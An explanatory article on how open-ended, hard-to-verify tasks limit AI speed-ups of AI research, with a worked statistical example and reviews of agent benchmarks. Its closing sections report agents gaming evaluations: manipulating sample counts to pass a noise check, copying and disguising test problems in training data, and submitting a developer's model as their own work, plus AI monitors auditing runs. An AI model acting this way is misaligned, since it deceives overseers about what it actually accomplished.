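# Open-ended research tasks as a limit on how far AI can speed up research and development

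## What makes a research task open-ended or hard to measure

Research and development in artificial intelligence (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI companies now give a growing share to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, attributes more than 80% of the code the company merged in May to its Claude models.

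AI agents can finish very large programming jobs when a computer can easily check the result. They do much worse at open-ended tasks, where they are given a goal and must choose the method, the evidence and when to stop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume agents will soon do AI research themselves. The accuracy of those forecasts therefore depends heavily on how much of research is open-ended and how much that part slows the rest.

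### The research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same amount of computing if it were trained on the hardest texts last. Choosing this question over many others is already part of the research. To test it, she decides how large a model to train, how many times to train it, and what to compare it against. She then writes the code, runs it, interprets the results, and decides whether to continue, try a variant, or drop the idea, after which the cycle starts again.

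Building and running experiments can be checked automatically. Code can be run against tests, a fast version of a program can be compared with a trusted slow version, and a training job that crashes usually leaves an error message. The choice of question and the design of the experiment have no comparable checks. Interpretation can be partly checked. A program can calculate whether the difference between two runs exceeds the usual noise, but predicting whether that difference would hold in a model a thousand times larger takes judgement, as does deciding what to do next.

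OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own use of agents by nearly the same steps: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. The list comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which found the standard American catalogue of occupations far too vague for tracking the automation of AI research. Between January and August 2026 OpenAI's researchers gave agents more work of every kind, yet high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. (A share of text is a poor guide to importance, since the decision to kill a project may take one line.)

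Kirgis and colleagues explain the gap in terms of hill climbing, which means making repeated small changes to a result and keeping those that raise its score. An agent can make a program faster this way, but it has no score to guide it when it must pick candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and start over.

Open-endedness comes in degrees, though. Anthropic says its new employees carry out tasks that someone else specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and find the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By the company's account, Claude can now find the method in engineering but still falls well short of people at choosing goals. In one of the company's examples, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster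 and little else. Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. The task was open-ended in the sense that nobody had specified the method. But Claude could easily test each guess by changing one setting and checking whether the job still crashed, which probably made the task far more tractable than its vague instructions suggest.

### Three properties of a task

People tend to conflate three questions when they call a task "hard to measure". The first is whether it has a metric, a number by which everyone agrees to judge the work. The second is whether that number is quick and easy to obtain and accurately reflects the real goal. The third is whether raising the number takes new ideas or only patient work with known ones.

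A metric can exist and still be nearly useless from day to day. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a sentence to propose but would take years to test on a population. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality with little noise, and the score is continuous, so it can rank imperfect attempts. Only the first condition concerns whether a metric exists. The next two concern how quickly it can be applied, and the last two concern how well it measures quality.

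It is easy to overlook whether a score faithfully reflects the result researchers want. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that must train a good small model. The agent could meet every stated condition on accuracy with a model that takes a minute to produce each fragment of text. That model would get an excellent score but be too slow to be useful. A milder version of this problem arises whenever researchers use a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for the result they care about.

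A task can need new ideas even when its answers are easy to check. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A proposed answer can be checked perfectly and instantly, but the best one is far from obvious. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score well, has made progress on puzzles of this type, and Wei describes its method as a clever form of guess-and-check. A very large number of guesses can partly replace insight when each check is almost instant, but not when each one takes a week of computing.

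Four tasks show how the properties come apart.

| Task | Does a metric exist? | Is it cheap, quick and faithful? | Does progress need new ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program to another language | Yes: the same outputs as the original | Yes, as far as the tests cover the program's behaviour | Seldom |
| Tuning a small model | Yes: prediction error or training time | Cheap and quick; a doubtful proxy for large models | Some, and more once the easy gains run out |
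| Improving a large training run | Yes: the compute needed to reach a given quality | No: a faithful test costs a great deal, and cheap tests are proxies | Often |
| Answering a new research question | No agreed number | No: experts must read and judge the work | Yes |

A ported program is easy to check because the old program gives the right output for any input. Tuning a small model is nearly as easy to measure. An agent changes the training code, trains the model briefly, reads the score and tries again.

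A task can be hard to measure even when its metric is clear, as with a large training run. Ryan Greenblatt notes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" is software engineering) that checking many optimisations of a full-scale run takes expensive experiments. Some optimisations also change what the model learns. For example, letting parts of the computation proceed without waiting for one another speeds up the run but may produce a somewhat worse model, and small-scale tests may not reveal how much worse. The five researchers from leading AI companies interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) similarly said that the search for better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of compute.

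A new research question has no numerical score to measure progress. Human judgement can replace one, but it is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. An agent that tried to improve its work using such judgements would mostly be responding to noise in the reviews.

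### Why cheap checks help twice

The first benefit comes in training, before anyone gives the agent a job. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so a developer needs a way to score the attempts. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that an AI can practise a task if the environment allows fresh starts, many attempts and a reward for each attempt. Wei's claim is more a generalisation from the field's recent history than a law, but it seems right as a description of that history, in which most popular benchmarks were easy to score and models went on to solve most of them.

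The second benefit is that the agent can check its work as it goes. It can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat for as long as the budget lasts. Bad decisions then waste little besides time, because the next round of tests exposes them. If the tests may be wrong, several agents can write separate sets. Without this loop, an agent with mediocre judgement makes a mistake, fails to recognise it and builds on it. Kwa and colleagues saw this on a small scale in two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, where the agent had to work out a hidden function and every probe of it was costly.

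Greenblatt says he had failed to account for both benefits at once, and he now sorts tasks into three levels:

1. Tasks that the agent itself can check easily and cheaply.
2. Tasks that developers can readily check for training and evaluation, but that the agent can't easily check while it works.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

A competition problem with a withheld answer key would belong at level 2, because the developer can quickly score a thousand attempts but the agent has to judge for itself whether its answer is right. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more between levels 1 and 2 than between levels 2 and 3. If so, the ability to check one's own work during a task matters more than the training signal, since agents lose that ability between levels 1 and 2. This is one practitioner's reading of a handful of demonstrations, including his own trials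 on large software projects, and nobody has measured the two gaps in a controlled way.

He treats ideation, the need for ideas that are not already on the internet, as a separate dimension. The more a task depends on clever ideas, the less an agent can rely on iteration. A lot of software is just a long list of things that need doing, but software that runs across many machines or uses intricate algorithms is hard to build piece by piece, because somebody has to understand the whole first.

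Agents do best on tasks where results are easy to check and new ideas matter little, and Greenblatt thinks not much of today's AI R&D is like this. His examples of work that qualifies are writing an optimised version of an experiment from a precise specification, building well-specified internal tools, and experimenting with prompts or scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) when a good, cheap benchmark exists. He is unsure whether building training environments for models qualifies, since flawed environments are not easy to spot. Most of the rest needs expensive tests, taste in choosing ideas and interpreting results, or both.

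### Time horizons and messy tasks

The usual yardstick for agents is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation group METR, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related fields, timed skilled people on most of them, ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

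p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, p is the model's chance of success, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recently, Anthropic reports a doubling time of about four months and cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

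But all of the tasks were scored automatically, so the horizon describes the easier end of the range. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a resource was scarce, the situation was novel, or the agent had no way to check its answer as it worked. Models did much worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict. The average success rate fell by roughly 8.1% for each extra point of messiness.

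The average task scored only 3.2 points out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas the paper rates "write a good research paper" at between 9 and 15, so METR had not measured research of that kind. Extending the straight line that far would subtract between about 47 and 96 percentage points from the success rate, but the line probably doesn't hold at those scores.

Success rates still rose about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. For tasks under an hour, both groups gained 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. The raters also chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the day, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness on success rates. Changes that make a task messier for people don't always make it harder for models. When the team scrambled the file names in a search task and reworded the question to match, people needed 53 minutes instead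 of 24, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%.

Greenblatt estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected them to be four times longer. He thinks they are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on the suite. These are rough guesses, but if they are roughly right, a single horizon figure is a poor measure of AI's ability to do research as a whole.

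### Amdahl's law

When some steps of a job speed up enormously and others hardly at all, how much faster does the whole job go? Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the simplest answer. Let p now stand for the share of the original working time that speeds up, and s for the factor by which it does. The other steps take as long as before, so the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

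If 80 days of work in a 100-day project become 100 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 0.8 of a day and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 20.8 days, which makes it about 4.8 times faster. Even if the fast part took no time, 20 days would remain, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 5. Making the fast part 1,000 times faster instead of 100 raises the overall speed-up only to 4.98. Extending the hundredfold speed-up from 80% of the work to 90% raises it to 9.2.

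The slow steps also take up a larger share of the project's time, rising from 20% of the original project to 96% of the accelerated one. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the least automatable tasks absorbing more of its researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of Kirgis's co-authors, warns that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would bring only a small gain overall. The size of that gain depends on p, the share of the original project that AI speeds up. If p is one half, the whole project goes just under twice as fast.

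The law assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. If easily checked tasks took almost no time or money, a laboratory might run vast numbers of tiny experiments instead of a few large ones. Greenblatt thinks that in the extreme case this would massively accelerate AI research, even if agents did not improve at anything else. Richer models, such as the one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), include bottlenecks in human labour, compute or data. They also allow higher output to pay for more compute, which eases those bottlenecks.

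## A worked example: raising one number in a large training project

To see how costly tests affect work on a large training run, suppose a team wants to cut the compute needed to train its company's next language model. Its key metric is the compute a run uses to reach a fixed prediction error on a set of test texts. The team has tuned its training recipe for years, so most new ideas will help little or not at all.

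All figures for this team are illustrative. A full training run costs $100 million. A medium run uses a thousandth of that compute and costs $100,000, and a small run uses a hundred-thousandth and costs $1,000.

### From idea to full run

Someone proposes a change, such as a new rule for how far the model's weights move at each training step. The proposal takes a few minutes to write, and no one can show yet whether it is any good. The team has hundreds of similar proposals and chooses among them by judgement.

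An agent can still check its own work with a small run, which returns a score within an hour. But the score only measures whether the change helps a small model.

Ideas can't be checked as quickly at the next step, where a medium run takes several days and the team can do only a few dozen for each round of ideas. Someone has to decide which of the changes that worked in the small model to test in a medium run, and what to conclude when a change that saved 3% in the small model saves 1% in the medium one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks, gives the decision to scale up a training recipe as an example of a task that needs taste. It splits such tasks especially finely because people seem to disagree about them.

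The team then integrates the surviving changes into the company's shared recipe, along with other teams' changes, and checks that the code still runs fast across thousands of chips. The company does the full run once. It doesn't spend another $100 million to train the same model without the changes, so the team never directly measures how much its work saved. The team can only compare the outcome with predictions based on the smaller runs.

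### Small gains and noisy runs

Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the texts are random. Suppose the compute needed to reach the target varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1%. To test a change, the team trains n models with it and n without it (the two "arms" of the test) and compares the averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of

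noise × √(2/n)

The team wants chance alone to produce a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, which puts the bar at 1.96 standard errors. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and for that the gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the bar. So the gain must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (noise / effect)²

A 2% gain then needs 4 runs per arm and a 0.5% gain needs 63. (This assumes the team knows the noise level from past runs. If it doesn't, the smallest tests need a run or two more.)

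| Real gain | Runs per arm | Cost with small runs | Cost with medium runs | Saving on one full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | $8,000 | $800,000 | $2 million |
| 1% | 16 | $32,000 | $3.2 million | $1 million |
| 0.5% | 63 | $126,000 | $12.6 million | $500,000 |

At medium scale, testing for a 2% gain pays for itself, while testing for a 0.5% gain costs 25 times what the gain would save. Each time the gain halves, the team needs four times as many runs to detect it and saves half as much money, so the cost of testing per dollar saved rises eightfold. This is why mature projects are so expensive to improve. Early on, when a good idea might save 20%, a single run per arm is more than enough. Years later, the remaining ideas may be just as clever, but the team can hardly afford to test which ones work.

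The table is somewhat too pessimistic. A gain also lowers the cost of every later model that uses the same recipe. Giving both arms the same starting weights and the same order of texts may cancel part of the noise. The team can also test several changes together. If it switches each of ten changes on or off at random across the same 126 runs, it can measure all ten effects roughly as precisely as it could have measured one, provided the changes don't affect each other. Testing a 0.5% gain at medium scale then costs $1.26 million per change, still more than double the saving on one run.

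### Picking winners among a thousand tweaks

An agent can try a thousand changes where a person might try ten, but the more changes it tries, the better the best one will look by chance. Suppose all 1,000 changes are useless, the team knows the baseline exactly, and the agent tests each change once in a small run with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1%. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless change will look about 3.2% better than the current recipe. With 100 changes the figure would be 2.5%, and with ten it would be 1.5%.

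A hill-climbing agent would record about seven successive improvements over those 1,000 tests. Its log would look like steady progress from zero to 3.2%, but the model would be no better than at the start.

Real batches contain some good ideas, so suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes each save 1% and the other 950 do nothing. The team keeps whatever looks at least 2% better in a single run. About 22 useless changes pass, along with about 8 good ones. The useless changes that pass show an average gain of 2.4% and the good ones 2.5%, so the team can't tell the two groups apart by their scores.

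Repeated runs separate the good changes from the useless ones. If the team gives each of the 30 survivors 16 fresh runs, the noise in each average falls from 1% to 0.25%. A bar of 0.5% now removes nearly all the useless changes and keeps nearly all the remaining good ones. The team has to leave the original score out of the average, because that score is high partly through luck. The whole procedure takes about 1,480 runs, compared with 16,000 if every change had received 16. But the team lost 42 of the 50 good changes at the first cut.

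With small runs, this costs about $1.5 million, and eight real gains of 1% could repay that several times over if they transfer to the full model. With medium runs, it would cost $148 million, more than the full training run. So an agent's ability to try huge numbers of tweaks is worth very little unless runs are cheap.

Fresh runs don't protect against a change that only suits the test texts. To catch such a change, the team needs a held-out test, a set of texts that played no part in choosing the change. This works only if the team uses the test sparingly, because an agent that sees the held-out score after every attempt will start selecting on that score too, and the score of the change it picks will again be partly luck.

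### From small models to large ones

Even a real gain in a small model may shrink or grow in a model that takes 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this has mattered a good deal in the history of language models. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models, removed well-known innovations one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same error. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and most gave less than twofold.

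They attribute most of the progress they can explain to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The larger was the move from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Someone who compared the two designs only at the smallest size would have picked the transformer but badly underestimated its advantage at larger sizes.

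The other change corrected a mistake that came partly from small-scale testing. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the rule gave too little of the budget to text, and that model and text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error to the small models Kaplan's team had used, and to how the team counted parameters (the numbers a model learns) and set up the start of training. Within the range that Kaplan's team tested, the two rules are about equally efficient. Their efficiency diverges only beyond that range, so repeating the tests at the same sizes would not have exposed the problem.

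In the imaginary project, suppose a change makes small runs 2% less efficient, but its effect improves by 2.3 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Medium runs, which use 100 times the compute, would be 2.6% more efficient, and the full run would be 10% more efficient. A team that screens ideas with small runs would have rejected this change. If the signs were reversed, the team would have adopted a change that makes the full run less efficient.

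The usual remedy is to test at several sizes and extend the line. This magnifies the noise, however. On a scale that counts tenfold steps in compute, the medium run is two steps above the small one and the full run is five, so a straight line gives

gain at full scale = 2.5 × (gain at medium scale) − 1.5 × (gain at small scale)

Extrapolating also multiplies the errors in both measurements. The variance of the answer is 2.5² + 1.5² = 8.5 times that of a measurement at one size, so the team needs 8.5 times as many runs at each size to compensate. Measuring a 2% gain now takes 34 runs per arm instead of 4. The medium runs alone cost $6.8 million, compared with a saving of $2 million. The whole calculation also assumes that the line stays straight.

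Gundlach and colleagues' results are more reassuring about ordinary tweaks, though. They compared a modern transformer with a version lacking four improvements made after 2017, and the performance gap stayed about the same as compute grew. The gap between two common methods of updating the weights also stayed about the same. Small tests may therefore be a decent guide to many of the changes a team tries in a normal week, but a poor guide to the few that matter most. This is uncertain because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. They extrapolated their figures for 2023-scale models from small ones, the same kind of inference that misled Kaplan's team.

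Changes also interact. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, including the switch to the transformer, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. One likely reason is that several improvements fix the same problem, such as unstable training, so once one has fixed it, the others add less. A team with twenty candidate changes has 190 pairs that might interact, far too many to test one by one.

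So it will probably test the whole bundle. The advantage is that ten changes worth 0.5% each should together save about 5%, which a single run per arm can detect. But the bundle can do better than the current recipe even if one of its changes is harmful. And once the bundle becomes the new recipe, a change that failed last year may be worth testing again, and one that succeeded may no longer help. Somebody has to remember these results and guess which are out of date.

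### When the number stops tracking the goal

The team's metric is a proxy for what the company wants, which is a more useful model for the same money. The team can raise the number in several ways without achieving that. Training on texts that resemble the test texts lowers the error on the test but may do nothing for customers. Some changes use fewer arithmetic operations but run slowly on real chips. If the team tunes a new method more carefully than it tuned the old one, the gain from the extra tuning will look like a benefit of the method. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an agent that tries enough variants and keeps the best scores will come across such shortcuts. Somebody has to read its changes closely to notice them.

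Even an honest metric can become less useful as a project advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But matching GPT-2 is now a small job, and for the reasons above, further savings on it may be a poor guide to progress on the largest models. The paper adds that a fuller measure would account for scale and for what the models can do. A team can switch to a harder target, but it then can't easily compare new results with its older ones.

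The choice of baseline also matters. Gundlach and colleagues show that when gains depend on scale, the same series of models can seem to improve exponentially measured against one older algorithm and not at all against another. An agent could truthfully report either figure, so deciding which comparison the company should care about is part of the research.

### What companies spend on experiments

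The best-known estimate of how much of this testing goes on is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the other 90% covers experiments, basic research, the generation of artificial training data and models that companies train but never release. Describing it all as the cost of experiments, as people sometimes do, is therefore slightly inaccurate. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while jobs wait or crash, so their share of the calculations is probably lower than their share of spending, which is what these figures measure.

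The estimate is rough. The totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the last quarter. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Those ranges imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the broad conclusion is fairly safe for that model.

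Final training runs also made up a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed that spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. Final runs came to 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that followers spend less on exploration because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work, but Z.ai's doesn't. Much of MiniMax's higher share also depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

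More recent figures show the total growing quickly, but they don't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's R&D compute would reach about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts R&D at roughly half of OpenAI's compute for that year, with the rest going to inference (running finished models for users).

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. The $5.93 billion estimate, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, is about five times the figure for the same months of 2025. According to the filing, Anthropic's customers also want more compute than it has. Besides costing money, a medium-sized test there occupies chips that could be serving customers or running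 someone else's experiment.

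## Small training problems with an automatic score

The imaginary team's biggest obstacle was the expense of a faithful test. Kirgis and colleagues observe that most work on AI agents that do AI research avoids this obstacle by giving the agent a fixed metric and having a program score the result. The training problems are usually so small that a run takes minutes or hours. Researchers can easily see whether agents improve the score, but it's harder to tell whether they did so by tuning known parts or by finding a new method, and whether the gain would hold outside the test.

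An early example is RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that Wijk and colleagues built to compare agents with human experts under time limits. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues later included the RE-Bench problems in the set of tasks used to calculate METR's time horizons. An eight-hour limit restricts a test to problems on which a person can make visible progress in a working day. Newer tests let agents work for up to eight days.

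### Making a fixed program faster

With each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times over the starting code. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times, and it calls Claude superhuman at this part of research.

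That seems fair for this task, but the human figure only measures how long a person needs to reach a modest target, not how far they would get in a week. A 52-fold speed-up is also possible only because the starting code was slow, unlike the imaginary team's well-tuned recipe.

The task has little to do with developing new methods either. The goal and the checks are fixed in advance, and Anthropic describes the work as optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. The speed-up may also depend on the hardware. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, says in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that Anthropic's automated AI R&D evaluation optimises a model on a CPU node, a machine with ordinary processors. If that is the same test, some of the techniques that work there may be useless on the thousands of AI chips in a large training run.

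### Karpathy's autoresearch

An agent comes closer to doing research when it can change how a model learns and must test whether the model learned better. Karpathy's autoresearch, released in early 2026, is a very simple example. It has three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the model and its training loop, which the agent may edit freely. The third contains instructions on research strategy, written by a person. The agent edits the code, trains a small language model for a few minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats the process.

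Fortune (2026) reported that an agent Karpathy left running for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When he applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, its training sped up by 11%. Each change contributed about half a percent on average, and the imaginary team lacked the resources to test gains that small one by one at medium scale.

Nearly all of this was tuning. Garry's List reproduces the log of a session in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83. It halved the amount of text in each training step, raised several learning rates (which set how far the weights move at each step), and shortened the stretch of text that some layers can see. The site claims that every change the agent kept helped and that it was right to discard the rest. The log isn't enough to establish that, since some of the kept changes may have scored well by luck. The 11% speedup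 on a larger model is much better evidence, since lucky scores on the small model wouldn't speed up a different one, but it only shows that the 20 changes helped when combined, not that each of them did.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by Keller Jordan, agents can compete against people who have been working on the same problem. In one track, entrants train a language model with 124 million parameters and may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and related settings, such as the learning rate and the starting weights. The score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a fixed prediction error, and fewer is better.

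Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes how two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, worked on this track for about two weeks. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Opus reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

However, the agents could read the other entrants' public submissions and relied on them heavily. Opus's record recipe included an optimizer, Contra-Muon, from one of these submissions. Opus had stopped working and found Contra-Muon only after the researchers restarted the agent. In a separate session, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to correct agents that had broken the rules or spent too long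 on one method.

The agents were better at sweeping through settings than at designing comparisons. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, so they may have dropped good ideas because the learning rate was wrong. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. In one session, a thorough round of removals and retuning saved about 20 steps, because some components were harmful.

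In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models, 153 runs and no internet access. Each run had eight H200 chips, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps, but the contest had not yet accepted it.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of agent time | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
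|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 had reached about 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's submissions. The comparison suggests that borrowed ideas accounted for much of the May result, but it is only a rough one because GPT-5.5 also had far more time and some human help in May. In August, Fable 5 did much better than the May result without borrowing anything during the run.

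Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the best results somewhat overstate how well the models typically do. Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether the company gave every model the same time, the same number of experiments or the same amount of text to write.

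None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to ones in the literature, and the best models stood out for how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single run, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models reran tests with borderline results, and after each improvement they checked whether the older parts of the recipe still helped. When Fable 5 could find no more gains from single changes, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together.

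In the better runs, the agent also handled noise well. The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. In 42 runs, it also discovered that the same recipe with the same random seed gives slightly different results each time, because the chips' arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. This noise is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so comparing recipes on a shared seed reveals smaller gains on the same budget.

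The strongest agents now show some research taste, at least when they can fail hundreds of times. No one knows whether their recipes would help train a large model, and Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that they would.

In earlier runs, agents had also found ways around the noise check, such as manipulating the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The company therefore made agents train each record recipe exactly eight times, on seeds they couldn't change, and set a threshold that a recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand tries. It also had another AI model audit the August runs every hour, but switched the audits off after hundreds of reports with no cheating.

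### PostTrainBench and the temptation to cheat

Post-training turns a base model, which can only continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on a single H100 chip to do this. Each agent received one of four small base models and one of seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. The agents got no starter code or training data, but could search the web and choose any method.

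The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without further training, and the versions post-trained by the models' developers scored 51.1%. Most of the agent's gain over the base models was probably easy to get. Base models often give a correct answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach around 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going much further would probably take harder techniques, perhaps including new ones.

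The agents did beat the developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program), while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google had built a general assistant, whereas the agent could optimize for one test at the expense of everything else. The agent also inadvertently trained on the test questions in some of its other function-calling runs, because the dataset's "train" portion contained them. The 89% run presumably passed the check for cheating, but it deserves some caution.

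The agents mostly used standard methods. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only agents running Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. The agents worked mostly on the data and the settings, sometimes writing ten versions of the same training script. Many stopped well before the ten-hour limit.

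Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues had another AI model inspect each run, and it flagged training on test material 23 times across five agents. Twelve of those flags came from Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded an entire science test and repeated it ten times so that the model it was training would memorise it. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work.

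Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the cheating that the inspector caught didn't raise the averages. But the inspector may have missed some, and the best agent was also the most frequent offender. Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke a rule that had probably dropped out of its working memory. It noted early in a run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, but did so more than four hours later.

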